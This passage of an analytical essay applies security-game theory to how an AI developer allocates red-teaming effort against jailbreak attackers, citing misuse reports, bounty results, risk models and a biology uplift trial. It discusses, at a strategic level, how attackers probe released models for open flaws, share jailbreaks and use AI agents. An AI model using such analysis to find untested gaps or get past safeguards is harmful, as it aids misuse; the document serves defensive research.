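In the standard security game, attackers know how likely the evaluator is to choose each allocation of testing effort, but not which one was drawn. Attackers can learn more from a released AI model. The developer has already drawn one allocation, fixed what the testers found and released the result, which stays the same until the next update. An attacker can ask for help with fraud, see whether the model gives it, and move on to malware if it doesn't.

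### When attackers can see the draw

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares attackers who see where a defender has put its sensors with attackers who know only the probability of each placement. In one example, two routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one sensor that never misses. Each undetected intrusion gives the defender −1 and the attacker 3, and each detected one gives the defender 1 and the attacker −1. An attacker who can see the sensor takes the other route, so the defender gets −1 wherever it puts the sensor. If the defender places the sensor by a coin toss and hides the result, the attacker does best to use both routes at once. The sensor then catches one of the two intrusions, and the defender gets 0.

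Randomising helps the defender only when attackers can't see which layout was drawn. Lin and colleagues argue that attackers who see the draw respond to each layout separately, so the defender gets a weighted average of what each layout would achieve alone. That average can't exceed the best layout's result, so the defender does at least as well by always using that layout.

The same thing happens in the fraud and malware example. The evaluator has one probe and uses it on fraud with probability *x*. If it probes fraud, only malware is open, both types attack it, and the evaluator loses 10. If it probes malware, both types attack fraud and the evaluator loses 2. Its expected loss is 10*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + 8*x*, so it should always probe malware and lose 2. When the draw was hidden, the lowest expected loss was 1.5 if 70% of attackers were opportunists and 0.97 if 95% were, so hiding the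 draw reduced the loss by 0.5 and 1.03 respectively.

The prior no longer matters here, because only one target is ever open and both types attack it. With three or more targets, the prior could matter again, since the types might attack different open targets.

### Dividing effort instead of drawing lots

An evaluator that randomises puts all its effort on one target, chosen at random, while an evaluator that splits its effort works on both targets every time. The two approaches can look alike because both can give every target some coverage, but when effort is split, chance affects only what the testers find.

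Suppose the evaluator gives a share *x* of its effort to fraud and the rest to malware, and each target closes independently with a probability equal to its share. Attackers then see which targets stayed open. If both are open, opportunists attack fraud and specialists attack malware. With 95% opportunists, the evaluator's expected loss in that case is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.4.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss |
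|---|---|---|
| Both closed | *x*(1 − *x*) | 0 |
| Only fraud open | (1 − *x*)² | 2 |
| Only malware open | *x*² | 10 |
| Both open | *x*(1 − *x*) | 2.4 |

The expected loss is 2(1 − *x*)² + 10*x*² + 2.4*x*(1 − *x*), which simplifies to 2 − 1.6*x* + 9.6*x*². Its slope, −1.6 + 19.2*x*, is zero at *x* = 1/12, where the loss reaches its minimum of 1.93. That is only slightly below the loss of 2 from always probing malware, but a random draw with the same odds would give an expected loss of 2.67. With 70% opportunists, the loss becomes 2 + 0.4*x* + 7.6*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 0, so the evaluator should give fraud no effort.

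If attackers could not see the results, splitting effort and randomising would lead to the same expected loss for any given *x*, because each target would have the same coverage either way. When attackers can see the results, randomising does worse because a random draw always leaves one target open for them to find, whereas split effort sometimes closes both.

Splitting looks better when the evaluator has a larger budget and each extra probe adds less than the one before. Suppose each probe has a 2% chance of finding its target's flaw, as in the earlier coverage calculation, and the evaluator has 140 probes. Let *a* be the probability that the fraud flaw is still open and *b* the same for the malware flaw. With 95% opportunists, the expected loss is 2*a* + 10*b* − 9.6*ab*. Every probe cuts either *a* or *b* by 2%, so the product *ab* depends only on the total number of probes, and the evaluator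 only has to minimise 2*a* + 10*b*. It should use the first 80 probes on malware, which brings 10*b* down to about 2, and then divide the other 60 equally. The loss is 1.61, compared with 2.02 if all 140 probes go to malware.

In this version, the best division is the same for every mix of the two types, because the prior affects only the number that multiplies *ab*. This is useful to an evaluator that is unsure of its prior, but it depends on having two targets whose flaws are equally hard to find.

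### Attackers who see part of the draw

Some attackers can check one target but not the others. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. If an attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender loses 2 if it is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded. For target 3 or 4, the defender loses 1 if it is unguarded and gains 2 if it is guarded. If nothing leaks, the defender can cover targets 1 and 2 with probability two thirds each and targets 3 and 4 with probability one third each, for an expected payoff of 0.

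Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, the attacker can tell from target 1 which pair is guarded, and the defender's payoff falls to −1.33. If the defender varies the pairs more but keeps each target's coverage the same, it gets −0.89. So coverage alone no longer describes a defender's strategy well enough, because the attacker can use one target's status to guess another's.

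The best strategy in this example always guards target 1 and randomises only over the second guard, so the attacker learns nothing by looking. Its payoff is −0.33. An evaluator could similarly always cover the targets that attackers can check most easily, and randomise only over those that take longer to test. Finding the best strategy is hard in general, but Xu and colleagues have a fast method for cases where only a few targets can leak information.

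In Nagórko, Ciosmak and Michalak's *Two-phase Attacks in Security Games* (2023), the attacker chooses where to look. Two patrols guard four sections of a border, and smugglers are either small operators (80%) or large ones (20%). A large operator who gets through gains 50, 100, 150 or 200, depending on the section, and a small one gains a fifth as much. The defender loses roughly what the smugglers gain. Against smugglers who cross once, the best plan is to patrol sections 1 and 3 half the time and sections 2 and 4 the other half, which gives an average payoff of 0.7.

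A smuggling group can defeat this plan by first sending a small courier across section 1. If a patrol catches the courier, the patrols must be at sections 1 and 3, so the large shipment can cross at section 4. If the courier gets through, the patrols are at 2 and 4, and the shipment can cross at section 3. The defender's payoff falls to −175.

A plan designed for two-phase attackers uses all six pairs of sections, which makes each observation less informative and raises the payoff against them to −16.2. Against smugglers who cross only once, it yields −7.89 instead of 0.7. The best plan for a 17% chance of a two-phase attack gives up much less against one-time smugglers, yielding −0.82, and yields −24.9 against two-phase attackers. An evaluator who thinks scouting is merely possible should therefore still plan for it.

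Defending the border is easier than defending a released model would be. Nagórko and colleagues allow the attacker one scouting move and forbid a second crossing at the same place, because the first attempt brings a patrol there. Someone testing a model can make many attempts and reuse any flaw they find until the developer repairs it.

### When failed attempts are costly

Testing a model takes time, and a developer who notices a suspicious request may ban the account. These costs can restore some of the value of a hidden draw. Suppose that in the fraud example a failed attempt stops an attacker for good with probability *s*. Otherwise, the attacker moves on to the other target, which is always open. Attackers who carry on reach the open target whichever one they try first, so their first choice is the same as before. The evaluator's loss is therefore

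*s* × (loss if the draw is hidden) + (1 − *s*) × (loss if the draw is visible).

With 95% opportunists and *s* at 90%, the evaluator should still probe fraud two thirds of the time. Its loss is 1.60, so hiding the draw now reduces the loss by 0.40 instead of 1.03. If *s* is below 80%, the evaluator should always probe malware, whatever the mix of types. Moving a probe from malware to fraud prevents a loss of 2 but leaves malware open, which adds a loss of 10 if the attacker tries it. The move therefore helps only if fewer than one in five of the attackers who fail at fraud go on to malware.

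Banning an account is unlikely to stop as many as four in five attackers. Some will open another account, and others will read about a working jailbreak without having failed themselves. The value of randomising depends on how often a failure keeps everyone who might have learned from it away from the other target.

However, attackers do not see the draw perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. Attackers have the same problem. An attacker who gives up on getting malware from the model may have missed a flaw, whereas one successful request shows that the target is open. The odds therefore matter more for targets whose flaws take weeks of skilled work to find than for targets that anyone can check in an afternoon.

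A developer can also make successful tests work against attackers by learning from them. According to *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), existing filters can stop as few as 12% of jailbreaks of kinds they weren't trained on. The paper's filter flags unfamiliar prompts and trains on them, and after a median of two updates it stopped all the jailbreaks in the test. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that leaves the model unchanged but builds a separate store of safety rules from the attempts it has seen.

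An attacker who tests a flaw in such a system risks losing the use of that flaw. But the *AdaptiveGuard* test used ten existing jailbreak methods, so it does not show how well the filter would work against attackers who change their methods after each update.

### New draws with each release

ARMOR could draw new checkpoints every day, and a developer could draw a new allocation for every release. How much this helps depends on how long attackers take to discover what is open. Suppose attacks arrive evenly over the life of a release, and attackers at first know only the odds and later learn the draw. The formula for failed attempts applies again, with *s* now the fraction of the release's life during which the draw stays hidden. For a release that lasts three months, randomising beats always probing malware only if the draw stays hidden for more than about 73 days. AISI's testers found their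 first jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, although it worked only for single questions.

Repairs can also outlast a release, whereas a guard's protection ends with the shift. If the evaluator probes malware for the first release and the repair lasts, it should probe fraud for the second, so that both are closed. Drawing at random might send it back to malware. A fixed rotation suits a developer whose repairs accumulate, though it would be a mistake at an airport, where opening a new checkpoint closes the old one. If each new model reopens the old flaws, the evaluator should start with malware every time. The developer therefore needs to know how many of its repairs survive later updates.

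Choosing tests at random and keeping the choice secret is still useful when the other side has to act before the tests, as a developer preparing for a government test does. It is also useful against an attacker who must spend months preparing for one kind of misuse before the model comes out.

### Changing safeguards while the model is in use

A developer could also use moving target defence, which means varying its safeguards after release so that what an attacker learns soon goes out of date. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this to image classifiers using a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender has several neural networks trained for the same task and picks one at random for each image. One type of user submits ordinary images, and the other submits images altered to cause mistakes. The attacker knows the networks and the odds of each being picked, but not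 which one will handle a given image. Sengupta and colleagues find the odds with the method behind DOBSS.

The first test used three networks on handwritten digits. When every user was an attacker, the best single network misclassified 88.4% of the images. Choosing among the networks with equal probability lowered this to 76%, and using the probabilities from the game lowered it to 70%. The second test used six networks and a large collection of photographs. Under attack, choosing with the game's probabilities classified 42% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for most of the single networks.

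Even 70% is a very high error rate, and Sengupta and colleagues present the method as an addition to other defences. Each attack available in these tests was also aimed at a single network, whereas a real attacker who knew the odds could look for an alteration that works on several networks at once. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) later found that MTDeep offered minimal protection in one of their tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that attackers who adapt to a defence can also get past many published defences of language models.

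The theory of randomised classifiers went through a similar correction. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues argued that some randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one. They reported 55% accuracy under attack for their randomised method, compared with 42% for a standard defence. Two groups broke the method in 2022. One of them, Dbouk and Shanbhag, then worked out when randomising between two classifiers helps at all, in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023).

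Suppose an attacker can fool each of two classifiers on 50% of inputs, and on 10% of inputs can fool either one but not both with the same alteration. Choosing between the classifiers by coin toss then lowers the attacker's success rate from 50% to 45%. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that randomising helps only if this second percentage is larger than the gap between the two classifiers' failure rates. If the second classifier failed on 65% of inputs, the gap would be 15 points and the defender should use only the first. Randomising between two equally good classifiers can at most halve the attacker's success rate. In practice the gain is usually much smaller, because an alteration that fools one classifier often fools the other.

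Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method still showed some benefit, raising accuracy under attack in one test from 42.0% with a single network to 47.4% with a random choice among five. With four networks, the random choice did about as well as a rival method that ran all four on every image, and it used a quarter of the computation. For a developer, the main attraction of randomising among safeguards may be that it takes less computation than running them all.

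Redrawing for every request has another drawback when attackers can try again. Suppose a safeguard against malware runs on a random three quarters of requests. An attacker who keeps asking needs four tries on average to get through. If the developer drew once at release with the same odds, there would be a three-in-four chance that the attacker faced the safeguard every time. Frequent redrawing is therefore worse than a single draw when one success is enough and failed tries carry little penalty. Drawing once per account would stop attackers from getting through by repeating a request, but only if new accounts are hard to get.

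### Whether attackers would believe the odds

Even if the draw stays hidden, attackers have to believe the defender's odds. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason they would. A defender in a security game has to act every day, and an attacker can watch for a while before acting, so the defender can build a reputation for playing certain odds.

An AI evaluator has few chances to build a reputation for randomising as announced. Suppose it announces that it will probe malware with probability three quarters, and then probes malware for four releases in a row. This would happen 32% of the time under the announced odds, so attackers could not tell whether it was randomising. The evaluator would also have a reason to cheat, because if both types of attacker believed the announcement and attacked fraud, it could secretly probe fraud every time and lose nothing.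 Attackers who suspected this would no longer avoid malware.

An outside auditor could make the promise more believable by recording the odds, supervising the draw and publishing the records after the model is retired. An evaluator that always closes the most dangerous target does not need an auditor for this, because attackers can see the result for themselves.

### What to publish about testing

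An evaluator can benefit from publishing its odds of probing each target, but revealing which target it probed can hurt it. In the fraud example with 70% opportunists, the evaluator probes fraud with probability one quarter and keeps its choice of target hidden. If the specialists don't know the odds and attack malware, the evaluator loses 1.8. If it publishes the odds and the specialists believe it, they attack fraud and the loss falls to 1.5. If it also publishes which target it probed, the loss rises to 4.

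Developers also publish details of their testing because customers and regulators want to know how thorough it was. Readers can learn little about that from the total hours alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red-team results depend on who the testers are, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. Readers need these details to judge the coverage, but attackers can use them to guess what the testers missed. For example, if a report shows that nobody tested long conversations, an attacker can try those first. A developer could give the full details to a regulator and publish only the effort spent on each kind of misuse.

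Secrecy is worth more the longer attackers would need to find the same gaps themselves. The developer loses little by publishing if attackers need only an afternoon. An unrepaired gap that would take them months to find is worth hiding, though repairing it would be better.

### If attackers cannot see even the odds

Attackers may instead know nothing about the evaluator's plan, and then a Nash equilibrium may be the better model. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) proved that with one attacker type, the defender's best commitment is usually also a Nash equilibrium strategy. When it is, the defender can use the same odds whether or not the attacker observes them.

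In a Nash equilibrium of a security game, the defender's coverage probabilities make the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. The defender's best commitment must do the same. If a commitment left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could do better by raising coverage on all of the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites.

The proof requires that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. The defender can cover targets 1 and 2 only together, and would much rather the attacker chose target 1. If the defender commits to covering the pair half the time, the attacker is indifferent between the two targets and picks target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender always covers the pair, the attacker picks target 2, and the defender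 gets −2. A red team would face this problem if one repair always closed two kinds of misuse.

Such cases were rare in Korzhyk and colleagues' simulations when attackers chose one target, but much more common when they could attack several at once, as someone with a working jailbreak might.

Korzhyk and colleagues leave out games with several attacker types, and their result does not simply carry over to such games. In the fraud example, the best commitment and the Nash equilibrium have different odds when between about 83% and 86% of attackers are opportunists. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, study a related game in which the types represent what attackers believe about the system. They give a set of linear equations based on the payoffs and the prior. If the equations have a solution,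 the best commitment is also a Nash-type equilibrium.

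## What is known about who jailbreaks AI systems

The fraud and malware example takes as given which types of attacker exist, how common each type is, and what each would gain from an open flaw. A real evaluator has to estimate all three. Developers publish reports on the misuse they catch, and contests test how hard a model is to break. Researchers also model who attacks and how often, and run experiments on how much an AI model's help is worth. None of this evidence directly measures each type's share of attacks, which the evaluator needs for its prior.

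### Who developers have caught

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model and the user's way of accessing it could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage.

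Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) sought help developing malware. An evaluator needs figures like this because they show how many attackers chose a particular target. But the sample covers only cyber misuse, so it can't show how many attackers prefer malware to fraud.

The share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that attackers are getting more out of AI, but add that better detection may have contributed. Detection could in principle explain the whole rise, because an unchanged population of attackers would produce both figures if Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at catching the riskier users relative to the others.

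Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biology. The actors include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, sellers of commercial spyware, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. This is a reasonable first list of attacker types, but the report gives no probabilities for them. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

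Only one of these cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Perhaps the stronger safeguards on those models kept attackers away, or attackers found the weaker models good enough, or Anthropic failed to detect the attackers who succeeded. An evaluator planning tests for a new top model therefore has to guess who will attack it based on who misused weaker models.

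Other companies sort their cases differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases and gives their likely countries of origin; four probably came from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists seven named operations by kind: two scams, four covert influence campaigns and one case of what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. Google (2026) reports that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the persistent, well-resourced groups that security researchers track. But it had often seen private companies try to extract information from its models to copy them, and a list of attacker types limited to criminals and spies would omit these companies.

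These categories help investigators, but an evaluator needs to group attackers by type. In a security game, attackers of the same type want the same targets and respond in the same way when coverage rises. Two operations from one country may be different types, while a scammer in Cambodia and a scammer in Nigeria may be the same type. A ban also ends the developer's record of an attacker. The record shows what the attacker asked for, but usually not what they would have tried next if the model had refused, so the evaluator has to guess the attacker's second choice of target.

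### Why the attackers a developer catches are not a fair sample

Careless attackers are easier to catch than careful ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 attackers, 900 are novices and 100 are experts, and the developer catches half the novices but only one expert in twenty.

| | Novices | Experts | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All attackers** | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| **Caught** | 450 | 5 | 1% |
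| **Not caught** | 450 | 95 | 17% |

A developer that based its prior on its own bans would think experts were a tenth as common as they are. An error like this could change the plan in the fraud example. If 80% of attackers were opportunists and detection were equally skewed toward catching them, opportunists would make up 98% of those caught, far above the 86% at which the evaluator should switch plans.

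If the developer knew its detection rates, it could correct the count by dividing the number of attackers caught in each group by that group's rate. If it caught five experts at a rate of one in twenty, it would estimate 100 experts, which is the true number. But the result depends heavily on a rate that is hard to measure. If the developer believed it caught one expert in five, it would estimate 25 experts, or 3% of all attackers. If it believed it caught one in a hundred, it would estimate 500, or 36%.

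Testers could help measure these rates. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. In the paper's main test, paid testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer tells them whenever it would have banned their account. A developer could count these warnings separately for skilled and unskilled testers to see how quickly detection falls as skill rises. The result would be approximate, because testers who are caught lose only time and money, while criminals may also fear the police.

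Published figures leave out some of the attackers who are caught. Guru and colleagues kept only the banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail, and according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators identify the people behind an account only where the evidence allows. Both practices may favour attackers who used the model heavily and left long records. That could partly offset the bias towards careless novices or add to it, depending on who the heavy users are.

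Counting accounts also differs from counting people. If nine novices use one account each and one expert uses eleven, the expert is 10% of the people but holds 55% of the accounts. Some attackers don't use their own accounts at all. One criminal in Anthropic's cases spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) mentions a probably Russian influence operation that came back after earlier enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use several companies' models at different stages of their work. Adding up the companies' reports could therefore count the same group more than once.

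The most harmful types may be too rare to appear in any count. Even if the 832 accounts were a random sample of attackers, a type missing from it could still make up as much as 0.36% of all attackers (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If an attack by that type did 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the type could account for more than three quarters of the total expected harm. So a developer that had never seen anyone seek a biological weapon would have learned little about whether to test for such attempts.

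### What contests and shared jailbreaks can measure

Contests and bug bounties avoid the detection problem because people who find a flaw want credit for it. These programmes can show how much effort people of different skill need to break a safeguard, but not how common those people are among attackers or what attackers want, since contestants work on whatever the organiser rewards.

Published totals also don't show how much contestants differ. The more than 60,000 successful exploits in the 2025 competition could have come from 600 people with 100 each or 60 people with 1,000 each, which would suggest very different numbers of capable attackers. Averages can also mislead. If one tester in ten breaks a safeguard in 10 hours and the others need 1,000 hours each, the average is 901 hours, but an attacker as good as the best tester needs only 10.

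Differences of that size are plausible. Outsiders in the public bounty on Anthropic's safeguards found two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours, while AISI's testers found one within hours. The comparison is rough because the two groups tested different models with similar safeguards, and their jailbreaks may not have been equally useful. The bounty's 100,000 attempts averaged about 36 seconds each, so participants probably automated many of them or made small changes to earlier ones. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to the number of people.

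Clymer and colleagues propose recording, for each tester, how many harmful requests the model has fulfilled after each hour of effort. An evaluator could use these records to estimate how a probe by one kind of attacker compares with a probe by another. However, Clymer and colleagues also propose hiring contractors for their skill and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. This makes sense if the aim is to show that even people better than a novice would struggle, but it would distort an estimate of how skill varies among attackers because it excludes weaker testers.

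The same person can also be both a contestant and a criminal. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

Jailbreak prompts that people post online are another kind of evidence, but it is hard to count attackers from them. A prompt that appears a thousand times may have had one author, and many of the people who copy it are only curious. It is also hard to count attackers from logs of what users typed, because a request for malware may come from a criminal, a student or a security worker testing an employer's defences.

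Sharing also means that the person who finds a jailbreak need not be the one who uses it. Clymer and colleagues point out that people with no harmful aims may publish jailbreaks that novices then use. They propose letting testers search social media and black markets, and having the developer buy any jailbreak on sale for less than a novice might pay. A novice may be harmless on the day of release and a week later have a method that took an expert months to find, so for an evaluator, how fast jailbreaks spread may matter more than a novice's skill at finding flaws.

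### How risk models put numbers on attackers

Some researchers estimate the number of attackers without relying on records of AI misuse. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and sorted attackers by operational capacity (OC), a five-step scale from the RAND Corporation.

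| Tier | Who they are | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Redirecting invoice payments |
| **OC2** | One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft, selling access to networks |
| **OC3** | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Ransomware against small and large firms, knocking services offline |
| **OC4** | Leading cyber-capable institutions | Sabotage of small and large power companies |
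| **OC5** | A top cyber unit of a leading state | Espionage |

Each model has four main inputs: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. A prior over attacks should be based on the number of attacks per year, which is the product of the first two inputs.

In one scenario, OC3 groups use ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against small and medium-sized firms. To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues start from an assumed 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that about a third, rounded down to 200, are groups of the right size and skill. They then assume that 40% of these groups target firms of the chosen size, 40% of those use the chosen form of extortion, and 29% of those break in by the chosen route. This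 leaves about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

Murray and colleagues estimate that a ten-person group would make about 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500. They assume that six members work on attacks and that each attack takes one person about five days, so the group could make six attempts a week. Halving this to allow for delays gives about 150 a year, while their reading of past attacks suggests 350.

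Ten groups making 200 attempts each would produce 2,000 attacks a year. The low ends of both ranges give a total of 75, and the high ends give 20,000. Even if the evaluator knew that all other attackers together made exactly 2,000 attempts, this type could account for anywhere from 4% to 91% of attacks. Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but in practice the evaluator would also be unsure about the other attackers.

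Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the inputs to one model. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or attempts, than about chances of success. Language models acting as experts gave estimates close to the human ones for chances of success, but generally estimated smaller increases from AI in the quantities. Their estimates were also less uncertain, so an evaluator who used them to fill in missing numbers would get narrower ranges without having any more evidence. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact figures, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

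Two other choices limit what an evaluator can learn from these models. Murray and colleagues left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so the nine scenarios do not cover all attacks. They also assume that attackers can already use all of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, whether through a jailbreak or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The models therefore estimate how many people could benefit from AI, not how many would try to jailbreak a particular system.

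Clymer and colleagues consider only one attacker type, the novice, whom they define as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. Their safety case assumes that the AI system adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. Surveyed experts estimate how many attempts novices make per year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

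The model has only one attacker type, so there is no prior to estimate, but it does offer a way to measure the effort of an attack in time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected AI model would reach a 5% chance of success after ten weeks, and getting past the safeguards adds five more. The novice then needs fifteen weeks to reach 5%, and anyone willing to spend only twelve never reaches it. If the evaluator knew how long members of each type would persist, it could work out how many would decide not to attack at all. That information would also have to come from experts, since people who gave up early are the least likely to appear in any record.

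### What a jailbreak is worth to each type

An attacker's gain from an open flaw depends on how much the model's help improves their chances of success. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this help for novices in biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus. All could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The developers' safety filters were off, so the AI group was in roughly the position of an attacker with a working jailbreak.

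Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If novices without AI succeed 6.6% of the time, this means AI adds about two percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of two points to a gain of nine. A trial would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to reliably detect a gain of two points.

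The trial found clearer signs that AI helped with intermediate steps. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and finished one of the easier tasks about six days sooner. However, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These figures are a rough guide to how much a jailbreak helped a novice in 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which most attackers lack, and they presumably had no wish to hurt anyone. The trial did not test experts, who might gain less because they already know the basics, or more because they can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. Across their nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues found that AI sometimes helped the less capable attackers more and sometimes the more capable ones, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that novices always gain most.

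An evaluator can sometimes express the payoff from financial crime in money. The ransomware groups in Murray and colleagues' scenario hope for about $100,000 from each small or medium-sized firm that pays. Suppose AI raised the chance that an attempt leads to payment from 1% to 1.5% (both rates are invented). A group making 200 attempts a year would then receive one more payment a year on average, worth about $100,000. An evaluator has no comparable dollar figure for what a spy or a propagandist gains.

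Attackers gain less from jailbreaking a closed model if they can use an open-weight model instead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that closed models have already achieved. It reports that on 3 December 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. An attacker who runs a model privately also has no developer watching the requests and no account to lose. Jailbreaking the best closed model may therefore give an attacker who can wait only about a three-month head start, while an attacker who needs help this week gains the full difference in ability between the two models.

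The gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. The private tests may be the better guide because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on public questions.

General ability may also be a poor guide to harmful ability. Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at writing exploits before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An attacker relying on it for exploits might therefore be more than 93 days behind the closed models. But other open-weight models are available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that one of them, GLM 5.3, produced working exploits for the Firefox browser at a cost of roughly $1,000.

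Help that costs $1,000 would take the entire budget of an OC1 amateur but only a thousandth of an OC3 group's. If a jailbreak offered the same help for free, the amateur might have much more reason to look for one, while the group would hardly notice the saving. An evaluator could use such prices as an upper limit on a jailbreak's value, since no attacker should spend more on getting past a model's safeguards than the same help costs elsewhere.

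### When an AI agent carries out the attack

Dividing attackers into novices and experts assumes that skill determines what an attacker can do. AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task without supervision, weaken this link. In the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, the correlation between a user's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, so skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because Claude graded skill from users' prompts and use of tools, and the sample excludes anyone who did too little to be banned.

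The attacker with the highest possible score, a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike them, it had built a system that let Claude carry out much of the operation while people set the direction and controlled the most important decisions. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. CyberScoop reported that in one of Anthropic's cases, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation that produced exploits. Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

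These are selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate how many novices have gained an expert's abilities. They do show that an evaluator can't safely treat skill as a fixed feature of an attacker type, because some of the skill is now in software that other people can copy. If a capable attack agent became freely available, the share of attackers with expert abilities could jump between two releases even if no new people became attackers. Attackers' aims probably change more slowly, so types based on aims may stay valid longer than types based on skill.

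Agents also undermine estimates based on the hours people work. Murray and colleagues set a ceiling of three attempts a week by assuming each attempt takes about five days of someone's time. If an agent reduced this to one day, the ceiling would be 15. The groups' share of all attacks would rise even if the number of groups stayed the same.

Personal skill may remain more important in biology than in computer crime. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could get instructions from a model but had to do the laboratory work by hand, and most failed. An evaluator might therefore keep separate novice and expert types for biological misuse while grouping cyber attackers by aims and budgets.

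## The cost of wrong types, probabilities or payoffs

In the fraud and malware example, some wrong estimates about the attackers cost the evaluator nothing, while others multiply its loss almost sevenfold.

### Wrong probabilities

The evaluator's loss is 1.5 if it probes fraud with probability *x* = 1/4, and 20/3 − 6*p* if *x* = 2/3, where *p* is the share of opportunists. Probing with probability 2/3 is therefore better only if *p* is above 31/36, or about 86%.

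Suppose the evaluator believes that *p* is 0.95 when it is 0.70. It chooses 2/3 and expects to lose 0.97, but loses 2.47, compared with 1.5 if it had used the right value of *p*. The opposite mistake increases the loss by less. An evaluator that believes *p* is 0.70 when it is 0.95 loses 1.5 instead of 0.97.

An error in estimating *p* causes no loss if the estimate and the true value are on the same side of 31/36 (about 86%), because the plan is the same. For example, estimating 0.2 when the true value is 0.8 does no harm. If the two are on opposite sides, the loss is six times the distance between the true *p* and 31/36. This is at most 0.83 for an evaluator that wrongly chooses 1/4, but can reach 5.17 for one that wrongly chooses 2/3, so an evaluator with poor evidence has a reason to lean towards 1/4.

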